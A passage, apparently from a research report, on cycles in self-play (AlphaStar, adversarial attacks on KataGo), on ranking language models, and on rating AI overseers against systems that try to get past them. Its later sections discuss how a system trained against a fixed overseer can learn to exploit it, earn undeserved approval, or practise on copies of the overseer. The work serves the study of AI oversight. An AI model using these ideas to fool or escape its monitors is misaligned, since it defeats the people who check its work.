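One remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. In fictitious self-play, the program trains against an even mixture of all its predecessors. In theory, this mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, provided the program finds a best response each time. In rock, paper, scissors, the newest version keeps switching moves and remains easy to exploit, but each move's share of the history approaches a third, which makes the mixture hard to exploit.

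Training against an even mixture of old opponents wastes many games on ones the agent already beats easily, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) also notes. It also gives the agent little practice against a rare but dangerous opponent. Suppose an agent beats 99 old opponents 90% of the time and always loses to one more. It meets that opponent in only 1% of its games, so losing all of them barely lowers its average win rate.

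DeepMind's StarCraft researchers therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play. If the agent beats an opponent with probability $x$, that opponent gets a weight such as

$$(1-x)^p$$

and the agent meets opponents in proportion to their weights. With $p=2$, the agent in the example plays half its games against the opponent it cannot beat. Training then pushes up its worst result more than its average.

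### How many opponents are enough

Czarnecki and colleagues studied how many past versions a program needs to keep. They began with an idealised game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. The learner keeps a fixed number of opponents and repeatedly replaces one with a new strategy that beats all of them.

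The new strategy can't come from a layer below the strongest current opponent, since it would lose to that opponent. It can come from the same layer, but only for a limited number of steps, because it has to beat every opponent the learner still has from that layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the learner keeps climbing if it has at least as many opponents as there are strategies in the lowest layer it occupies, or in the widest layer if it starts below that one. In a game with a perfect order, each layer holds a single strategy, so one opponent is enough and plain self-play works.

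They tested the idea on the same tables of sampled agents they had used to look for the spinning-top shape. The learner started with the weakest agents in a table as its opponents, and repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest agent that beat the group on average. They chose the weakest such agent to avoid overstating how well the method works, since real learning algorithms often find only small improvements.

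A small example shows why the number of opponents matters. Suppose a game has rock, paper, scissors and a fourth strategy, the master, that beats all three. A learner that trains against one opponent at a time can cycle from rock to paper to scissors forever, because it can always beat its current opponent without finding the master. If it trains against a group with one copy each of rock, paper and scissors, those three only break even against the group, and only the master beats it.

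The real tables gave similar results. Training with small groups cycled in every game that people play. With larger groups, it reached stronger agents before getting stuck in a cycle, and above some critical size it reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment. No group was large enough in the disc game, while a single opponent was enough in a game made from Elo ratings.

These experiments are quite artificial. The learner picked from a list of about a thousand agents rather than inventing one, so "the strongest" means the strongest on the list. It also only had to beat its opponents on average, whereas the theorem requires it to beat each of them. Nobody can work out how wide the layers are in a large game without searching the whole game, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer can't calculate the right number of opponents.

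They also suggest that a program that searches ahead or begins by imitating people needs fewer opponents, because it starts high up the spinning top, where fewer styles of play remain to be covered. This would explain why self-play was enough for Go while StarCraft needed something more elaborate, but later experiments on Go make that explanation doubtful.

Keeping a varied group can also be a goal in itself. Balduzzi and colleagues compared training methods on Blotto, one of the games without a spinning-top shape. Training each new agent against the group's equilibrium mixture produced far stronger groups than self-play did, and training against an even mixture of opponents worked about as well. A variant that encouraged agents to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses did best. These results are for whole groups, whose members need not be strong individually, so a lab that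 deployed only one member would not get the benefit.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar is the largest well-documented attempt to deal with cycles in training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league of twelve learning agents, all of which began by imitating human games. Training lasted 44 days, and copies of the agents saved during that time brought the league to almost 900 players.

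Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained to beat all opponents. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past players chosen by difficulty, and most of the rest on old opponents they could no longer beat. The other nine were exploiters, which did not have to be good in general. Three main exploiters were trained only to beat the current main agents, and six league exploiters were trained to find strategies that no player in the league could counter. Once a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had reached its time limit, the system added a copy to the league and reset the exploiter to its starting point so that it would develop a new strategy.

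In smaller experiments on one map and one pair of races, the researchers changed the training method and measured two things. One was the agent's Elo rating against a set of test opponents. The other was its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training:

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play only** | 1519 | 46% |
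| **Self-play and prioritised past versions** | 1540 | 71% |

The 21-point Elo difference between the two agents is negligible and predicts a 53% win rate for the higher-rated one. But the agent trained only by self-play typically lost more than half its games against some earlier version of itself, which its rating barely reflected. Training against an even mix of past opponents also prevented most of the forgetting, but the resulting agent was rated only 1143, presumably because it played so many games against opponents from which it learned little.

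Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. A measure of the whole league's strength against other leagues, with each side using its best mixture of players, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

In the full league, the main exploiters did worse over time, and the equilibrium mixture gave little weight to old players. Vinyals and colleagues take this as evidence that training was not cycling. It is fairly good evidence, but every exploiter started from the same imitation of human play and had limited time to find a weakness, so a strategy far from human play would have been hard for any of them to discover.

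The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official server. They played anonymously, and the researchers stopped an earlier round of testing after players worked out that they were facing AlphaStar. The ranking therefore measures how well AlphaStar played against people who had little chance to adapt to it. Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

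### Self-play with language models

Researchers have recently begun to train language models in the same way, mostly to improve their reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) has one model play both sides of text-based two-player games and rewards it only at the end, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training is difficult because the opponent changes as the model learns, and it can become unstable because a single model has to learn to pursue opposite goals. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one model set tasks as a challenger and answer them as a solver, since human-written tasks are limited in number and difficulty. *GameSmith* (2026) extends zero-sum self-play to synthesised games.

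It is still an open question which opponents teach a language model best, and the question has a clear connection to AlphaStar. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) varies the training opponent from one that moves at random to one that searches ahead, in six games including Connect Four and Kuhn poker. It then tests the trained model against four fixed opponents. This is a sensible way to measure improvement, but it can't show whether an opponent trained against this particular model would beat it. The language-model work is about making better players, and a player can improve on average and still be easy to exploit. The clearest experiments on that problem still come from Go.

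### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search, measured in visits per move, then explores the most promising continuations. Even without search, the network is competitive with top professionals.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. Earlier attacks of this kind had worked on simulated robots, but those robots performed below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. KataGo was a much harder target because it plays Go at a superhuman level.

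The attacker learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, since copying KataGo's would have produced another strong Go player. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run the network on any position but could not see the network's weights. The attacker began with random play and would have lost every game to the full program, so it practised first on early versions of KataGo. As it improved, it moved to later versions and to deeper search.

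Wang and colleagues first found a trivial exploit. After 20 days of training on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of KataGo's training, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

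The researchers repeated the attack on the defended version of KataGo and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops only a move or so before it loses the ring. Training this attacker took under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

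| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| **Defended** | no search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| **Defended** | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| **Undefended** | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| **Undefended** | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| **Undefended** | 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. With ten million visits, it takes over an hour to choose a single move on a good home computer. The adversary's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%, but even the low end is remarkable against such a strong program.

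The attacker is nevertheless bad at Go. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the attacker. A rating based only on the attacker's games against undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits would put it about 620 Elo points above a superhuman program, while one based only on its games against amateurs would put it below them.

This cycle is much better established than most of those in match records. It rests on thousands of games with lopsided win rates, and other people have reproduced each part of it. A human can also use the attacker's strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, this researcher won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones.

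But much of the attack is specific to its target. An attack that worked on an early version of KataGo did not transfer well to later versions. Without further training, the final attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Even so, the attacker loses to amateurs, and any other player that weak would be expected to win essentially no games against these programs.

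### AlphaZero and poker

Timbers and colleagues had independently found much the same thing by training opponents against a different program, a copy of DeepMind's self-play program AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, those opponents won 90% of Go games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. At 800 visits, the copy probably plays at least as well as one of the world's top 200 professionals, but it is less certain whether it is superhuman.

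Poker programs gave an even more extreme result. In a test of leading programs from an annual competition in two-player no-limit poker, the best programs' average winnings differed by tiny fractions of a blind per hand (a blind is a forced bet at the start of the hand). A search for good responses to each program found that an opponent could win several blinds per hand from it. Every program was therefore much more exploitable than a player who folds every hand, who would lose only about three-quarters of a big blind per hand on average.

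Always folding is worse poker than the programs play, since it loses to everyone while they beat most opponents. But the competition results only ranked strong players separated by small margins, and gave no indication of how much a specialist could win from any of them.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked well against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different ring, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

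Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For the first defence, they started with the KataGo network and the attacker from the original study. They trained the defender against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved defender, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This might have removed the blindness to rings if the old design had caused it.

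| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 512 | 91% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **After nine rounds** | 512 | 81% |
| **After nine rounds** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed, although some made attacks harder. The figures in the table come from six different attackers. One attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The last attacker in the arms race won 42% at 65,536 visits and used 26% of the defender's compute.

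Most of the attacks still involved rings. The exception was the 91% result, in which the attacker tricked KataGo into giving away two stones in a way that brought a dead group back to life. Tseng and colleagues report that people can barely tell the ring attacks apart and find them about equally easy to defend against. The programs seem to have learned each variation separately without learning what the variations have in common.

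In the arms race, each new defender usually beat all the earlier attackers when it had at least 16 visits per move, and the attackers generally did well against earlier defenders. In these results, both sides appeared to improve steadily, with no sign of a cycle. Tseng and colleagues then trained a fresh attacker that had never played against the intermediate defenders, and it beat the final defender, which had come out of nine rounds of training, at 512 visits.

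They suggest trying several other approaches, including a much wider variety of attacks, and methods that train whole populations of agents. In their arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so finding them with less compute would allow many more rounds. It is reasonable to hope that this would help, but their experiments do not show how many rounds would be enough.

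### Can the spinning-top hypothesis survive?

Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the spinning-top hypothesis, which says that cycles become rare among very strong players. KataGo is stronger than any human, yet it is part of an obvious cycle.

The result rules out the simplest version, in which Go's strategies form strict layers and each layer beats everything below it. All the members of a cycle would then have to share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as some amateurs. Nash clustering has the same problem with these three players. The equilibrium mixture for any three-way cycle includes all of its members, so the attacker, the amateur and KataGo would be in a single cluster, however lopsided their results.

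Supporters of the hypothesis could reply that KataGo is still far from perfect play, where cycles are impossible. The attacker's win rate falls as KataGo uses more visits, which fits this reply. But Wang and colleagues never trained the attacker against KataGo at more than 131,072 visits, so the decline may partly reflect its lack of training against stronger settings. An attacker trained against ten million visits might have done better.

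This reply may well be correct, but it removes most of the hypothesis's practical value. Nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play. If a program can be far better than every human and still be in the wide part of the spinning top, then we can't assume that a "very strong" overseer has left that part.

Another possible explanation is that the earlier tests left out players trained to beat a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled no such agents for their board games. Human games had the same gap. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their study. This explanation has the most direct support, since the cycle appeared once they trained an opponent to exploit KataGo. If it is correct, cycles could be rare among strong players who try to win in general,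 while specialists that beat each of those players may still be easy to train.

Finally, unequal chances to learn explain only part of the result. The attacker could practise against KataGo for as long as it liked, while KataGo could not learn from its defeats. A human professional who lost to the ring trick twice would stop falling for it. The defence against the original attacker shows that adaptation matters, but the vulnerability also affected programs that the attacker had never trained against, and a new attacker still won after nine rounds in which both sides could learn. Amateurs also beat the attacker without special training.

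These three explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly right. The spinning-top hypothesis can still describe the players one is likely to meet in a tournament, but it offers no reassurance to anyone who expects an opponent to prepare specifically against them.

### Who adapts to whom

Whether an overseer is stronger than a system can depend on which side chooses second. With the two specialised overseers, the catch rate is 20% if a hostile developer can respond to the lab's choice. If the developer has to commit first, the lab can pick the right overseer and the catch rate rises to 90%, even though the four win rates are the same in both cases.

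In Go, too, the side that adapts last has the advantage. An attacker with a fraction of KataGo's computing power won nearly every game against a fixed KataGo, but a very small amount of extra training made KataGo safe against a fixed attacker. Reports of an overseer's catch rate therefore need to include which system, if either, had trained against the other, and which of them changed last.

A developer can accidentally create the more dangerous arrangement by rewarding a system during training whenever a fixed overseer approves its work. Like the Go attackers, the system then has a frozen opponent and as many attempts as its training budget allows. Even if the system does not start out hostile, training will reinforce any behaviour that earns undeserved approval, just as it reinforced the attackers' early successes.

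The comparison with Go is less alarming for a system already in use, because an attacker can lose games of Go without consequence, whereas a system caught in sabotage may not get another chance. The attackers also queried KataGo privately and constantly during training, which a deployed system may be unable to do with its overseer. But these protections are weaker if someone can practise on a copy of the overseer or on a similar one. The human expert copied the ring attack using only records of games in which it had worked, without KataGo's network or any practice software.

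A lab can also let the overseer keep learning. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update while an attacker is still searching for an exploit. This would make attacks harder, but each update would also make any earlier measurement of the catch rate out of date. The lab would then need to train new attackers against the updated overseer, because KataGo's developers solved the problem of beating old attackers almost immediately.

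## Comparisons of language models: how far they form an order

Researchers can play two Go programs against each other thousands of times, but few have that many results for one language model overseeing another. Oversight studies therefore often use each model's general score from a public leaderboard, which makes sense only if language models can be ranked. When people vote on ordinary chatbot answers, the models come close to forming a single order. The evidence for such an order is weaker when other models do the judging, and weaker still for games in which the players deceive each other.

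### How votes become ratings

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". Arena began with Elo ratings and now fits the Bradley–Terry model, the formula behind Elo, to all the votes at once, counting a tie as half a win for each side. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) explains that Arena sets the scale by fixing one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

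Length and formatting can sway voters, so Arena can also include a term for differences in style. *RSI Arena* (2026) fits its ratings with this term, so a model's lead there predicts its share of the votes when the two answers have the same style.

The score measures which answers visitors like. These votes do not test the separate skill of noticing that a system has hidden something.

### Criticisms of Arena scores

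The most detailed criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which studied 2 million votes on 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this.

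Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates a model's result even if the versions tested are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck easily explains the gap. With that much noise, publishing the best score from 27 identical copies would add about 22 points on average. That raises the predicted win rate against an equal model by only three percentage points, but it can move a model up several places in the ranking. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, so choosing among versions that differ can add more.

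Companies also received very different amounts of data. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of all votes, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Companies can train on the prompts they collect. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from Arena prompts, but had limited benefit on other tasks. A high Arena score may therefore partly reflect training on Arena data rather than general ability.

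Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters. A retired model keeps a rating based on old opponents and prompts, and unless skill is additive, ratings depend on which models are paired.

A few votes can also change the order of closely matched models at the top. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* reports that removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. The researchers picked those votes for maximum effect, so this is mainly evidence that the two leading models were nearly tied. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the public data do not identify voters, so one person may have voted many times. It also notes that a single ranking averages over many languages and tasks.

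### Does one score per model fit the votes?

These problems could make the scores wrong even if the models had a perfect order. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the assumption of one score per model directly, on 1.8 million Arena votes for 129 models. They suspected that it would fail for closely related models. Near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a vote between them depends on the few details in which they differ, and the better one should win more often than the scores predict. They therefore multiplied the score difference by a number $k$ that depends on how two models are related:

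$$a_{ij}=k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is again the log-odds that model $i$ beats model $j$, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their scores. Unrelated models have $k=1$.

| Relation between the models | $k$ | A predicted 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Versions of one model** | 1.37 | 63.5% |
| **Sizes within one generation** | 1.26 | 62.5% |
| **Same developer, different generation** | 1.12 | 61.2% |

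For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, more than the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed a difference in the same direction.

This breaks additivity but creates no cycles, because $k$ is always positive and the model with the higher score therefore remains the favourite in every pairing. Correcting for family relations moved no model by more than 8 points. Bakshi and colleagues also tried statistical models that allow cycles, but these improved predictions by about 0.02% at most and did worse on pairs of language models they had not been fitted to. These results are good evidence that, on average over many voters and prompts, language models form something close to an order.

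Some language models don't fit a consistent order. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three early models (RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy) whose Arena results fail even weak transitivity, though one model in the same data beat all the others. Chance can easily produce such a trio when the win rates are close to even.

The family effect matters for oversight because a lab may well use one version of a model to check the next. Even for ordinary chatbot answers, general scores make two such models look more evenly matched than they are. Comparing them directly corrects this and takes few votes. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 votes between two related models gave their win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes against other models left an error of 2.5 points no matter how many were collected.

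### Language models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask a language model to choose the better answer. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such verdicts are transitive. The researchers used AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions with stored answers from many models. Two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared the answers in pairs. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results.

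They chose four trios of models with different gaps in ability and counted the instructions on which a judge's preferences were intransitive:

| Gap between best and middle model | Gap between middle and worst model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large** | **Large** | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| **Large** | **Small** | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| **Small** | **Large** | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| **Small** | **Small** | 8.5% | 20.9% |

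A judge that flipped a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance. Its verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first. On more than 96% of the instructions, swapping the order changed its preference in at least one pair.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. Among 20 models, they found no three in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A overall. But AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against one baseline model, and these rankings changed a lot with the choice of baseline. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only four kept the same rank throughout.

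A table of pairwise results without cycles can still give many different rankings, depending on which opponent is used to compare the models. Ranking models reliably by their results against a single opponent requires strong transitivity, which the absence of cycles does not guarantee. Many of the differences between rankings may also be swaps between nearly equal models.

Xu and colleagues therefore had every model play every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They compared the new ranking with Arena's. Their reported correlations imply the following numbers of disagreements, out of 190 pairs of models:

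| | One baseline | Full tournament |
|---|---|---|
| **No correction for answer length** | 35 | 30 |
| **With correction for answer length** | 17 | 13 |

The tournament improved agreement with Arena, but correcting the judge's preference for long answers improved it much more. A full tournament also requires many comparisons, so the researchers propose matching each new model only with opponents near its estimated level. A newcomer to a list of 20 then needs about 5 opponents instead of 19. This smaller tournament agreed with Arena almost as well as the full one.

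### Consistent judges can still be wrong

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher rate of intransitivity, 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but it measures the share of answers that belong to any cyclic group when the judge compares seven models' answers to each question. One cycle can draw in many answers, and a judge that chose at random would put about 96% of them in such groups. The paper also treats a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. If A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, all three answers count as intransitive.

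They suspected that judges learn some of this inconsistency from training data. To test this, they trained a small model on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts, with and without a filter. Within each cyclic group, the filter ranked the answers by their number of wins and removed the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, about a fifth of the total. Filtering lowered the share of answers in cyclic groups from 64% to 51%. Removing a random fifth of the verdicts instead made little difference.

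The filter made the judge much more consistent, but its agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. A judge that always chose the longer answer would produce no cycles but would not be trustworthy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that asking judges to reason step by step made them more accurate but also more intransitive. A low rate of cycles is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another as an overseer.

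### Three sources of cycles

Noise is the simplest source of cycles. If a judge comparing nearly equal answers is effectively guessing, some of its guesses will form a cycle. Yu and colleagues compare such a judge to a person looking at neighbouring shades between yellow and orange. Averaging more verdicts removes random errors, and showing the answers in both orders reduces the effect of position.

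A judge may also weigh several qualities. Suppose answer A is the most rigorous, B the most detailed and C the most vivid. A judge that prefers whichever answer in a pair is better on two of the three qualities can produce a cycle, as a majority vote can, and collecting more verdicts would only confirm it.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to distinguish these two sources. They asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, repeating each comparison with different wordings and in both orders. They then tested whether random noise around one ordering could explain the departures from strong transitivity. In nearly all cases it could not, even when they held the wording and order fixed.

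A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ordering did. One ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about moral dilemmas, but its choices about jokes required about three. Some models' choices required several even for city populations, which have correct answers, so the orderings need not represent different values and might instead be different ways of guessing. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that a good statistical fit does not reveal the mechanism inside the model.

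Cycles are easy to find when an evaluator combines several measures. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranks models by majority vote among measures such as accuracy, running time and answer length, and finds widespread cycles. But it searches every combination of three measures from a list of six and counts a school subject as cyclic if any combination produces a cycle, so an evaluator who chose the measures in advance would find fewer.

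Finally, models can counter one another, as the Go attacker countered KataGo. Replacing the judge or playing more games would not remove such a cycle. Arena and AlpacaEval cannot detect it, because each model answers without seeing the other's answer and so cannot exploit its opponent's behaviour. The near-perfect order on Arena is therefore weak evidence for a similar order in contests between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it.

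Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, reword each prompt, look for inconsistent patterns in the verdicts, and remove them before ranking the models. This is sensible if the patterns are noise. But if they reflect a real trade-off between qualities, or one model's ability to exploit another, the cleaned ranking leaves out information its users need.

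### Questions a computer can check

Comparisons should be more orderly if no judge is involved. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models set each other multiple-choice puzzles about what a short Python program prints. A computer ran each program to find the right answer. The researchers repeated each question with different wrong options until they knew a model's success rate to within about 5 percentage points. The model with the higher rate won the comparison, and TrueSkill, a rating system related to Elo, combined the results.

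Gould and colleagues had four weaker models play first, then gave those models' puzzles to two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The puzzles clearly separated the two stronger models, and the ranking barely changed when these models began setting their own puzzles. The order in which they joined did not matter either.

Gould and colleagues describe the comparisons as transitive and stable. The evidence for stability is good, at least for these six models, but the evidence for transitivity is weaker. TrueSkill gives each player one skill estimate, so its ranking would be transitive whatever the results were. A direct test would be to check for cycles among trios of models.

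The design rules out cycles on a single puzzle. Each model has one success rate per puzzle, so if A does better than B and B does better than C, A must do better than C. An AlpacaEval judge compares each pair separately, so its judgments can form a cycle even on a single instruction. Cycles could still appear across many puzzles, since models have different strengths. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked below Sonnet 3.5 but always solved one puzzle that Sonnet 3.5 always got wrong.

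Weaker models could score stronger ones here because the computer supplied the solutions. One weaker model wrote no puzzle that it could itself answer more than 55% of the time, but its puzzles were still usable. A weak overseer with such a check can measure systems far above its own level, but the result is weak evidence about tasks where the overseer must judge the work without one. The check can also make the test useless for some systems, since a model that is allowed to run code solves every puzzle trivially.

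The game gave models a reason to exploit each other's weaknesses, and some results suggested they could. Among puzzles that the setter could answer reliably, most models did better relative to their rivals on puzzles they had set themselves than on puzzles set by others. But telling models how everyone had done on earlier puzzles hardly affected the rankings. Gould and colleagues expect more capable models to make better use of this information, which could make the order depend more on who sets the puzzles.

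### Games with hidden roles

Some party games resemble oversight more closely, because one side deceives and the other tries to notice. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion and votes. Engels and colleagues used Mafia, a closely related game, to study oversight. An ordinary rating mixes a model's skill with its luck in which roles it is assigned, since one side may win more often regardless of who plays it.

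*Game Arena* (2026) therefore splits each model's Werewolf rating into contributions from its roles. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings, with positive contributions both as werewolves and on the villagers' side. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* also lists them in the top two places in January 2026, though Google runs the competition and makes these models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in the middle of the table, had negative contributions as the Seer, a villager who secretly learns other players' roles.

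So the leading models were good on both sides, while some others were uneven. But a model that does poorly as the Seer isn't necessarily bad at detection. The Seer learns roles by checking one player each night, and must then convince the others without attracting suspicion. *Game Arena* suggests that these models struggled with the second task. An overseer that reports directly to a lab may not need that skill.

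Clocktower Radio is a leaderboard for language models playing Blood on the Clocktower, a hidden-role game in which the Good team has to find the Evil players, who try to stay hidden. In each match, two models play the same game twice and swap sides. Two models on the leaderboard have nearly equal ratings but different records on the two sides.

| | Rating | Wins as Good | Wins as Evil | Matches |
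|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K2.6** | 1747 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| **MiMo-V2.5-Pro** | 1743 | 88% | 58% | 26 |

Someone choosing an overseer by overall rating would see no difference between MiMo and Kimi, but MiMo scores higher at detection and Kimi at deception. The gap between the two roles is 28 percentage points larger for MiMo than for Kimi. The samples are small, and this difference is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

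Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* rates seven models at Werewolf, separately as wolf and as villager, from ten matches per pair. Each model therefore plays 60 matches. If it plays half of them in each role, the standard error of its win rate in one role is about 9 percentage points, so only large differences between models would be detectable.

Earlier studies also suggest that a model that is strong in one of the two skills can be weak in the other. *WOLF* (2025) reports that in one Werewolf tournament some models excelled at persuasion and others at deduction, and that in the game Hoodwinked, GPT-4 lied convincingly while detection was weak. The Hoodwinked result concerns how hard the two tasks are, so models could still rank in the same order on both. Most of these studies recorded only who won or was eliminated, not which lies the other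 players caught.

A correlation between detection and deception ratings over many models would be better evidence on this question, but even a high one would leave many exceptions. If both ratings follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.8, they will still rank about one pair of models in five in opposite orders. A lab that wants the better detector therefore needs to compare detection scores, even if the overall ratings are accurate.

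## Experiments that rate overseers and the systems they check

Engels and colleagues made the most direct attempt so far to measure oversight by relative strength. They gave each language model one score for overseeing and another for getting past an overseer, then estimated how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one. They wanted a failure rate that people could compare with the standards for other dangerous technologies. American regulators, for example, want less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of running a nuclear reactor.

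The estimates use a model's general score to predict its role scores, then use those role scores to predict the result of each match-up. Intransitivity can make the second prediction wrong. The first can be wrong for simpler reasons, such as a model being worse at detection than its general score suggests.

### Every model in both roles

Engels and colleagues chose 14 models that covered most of the Arena scale in early 2025, from Llama 3.2 3B at 1103 points to ChatGPT-4o at 1377. They used the Arena score as the general score, though they acknowledged that it measures ability imperfectly. The range is only 274 points, which means voters would prefer the top model's answer to the bottom model's about 83% of the time.

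Each model played the overseer (the "Guard") against every model, including itself, in the role of overseen system (the "Houdini"). A game with all 14 models therefore had 196 match-ups. Two of the four games had only 13 models, because Gemini Pro was no longer available by the time the debates were run and Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play the game about an AI trying to escape.

For each game, the researchers fitted the Rasch model to the whole table, which gave every model an overseer score $o$ and a system score $s$, both in Elo points.

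### From a general score to a role score

Engels and colleagues expect each role score to depend on the general score $g$ in three stages. Below some level $g_1$, models cannot really play the game, so their role scores are all equally low. Between $g_1$ and a higher level $g_2$, the role score rises in a straight line. Above $g_2$, models play as well as the game allows and stop improving:

$$\text{role score}=\begin{cases}e_1 & g\le g_1\\ e_1+m\,(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ e_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

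The slope $m$ is the number of role points a model gains for each general point it gains. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points on Arena gains 50 in the role.

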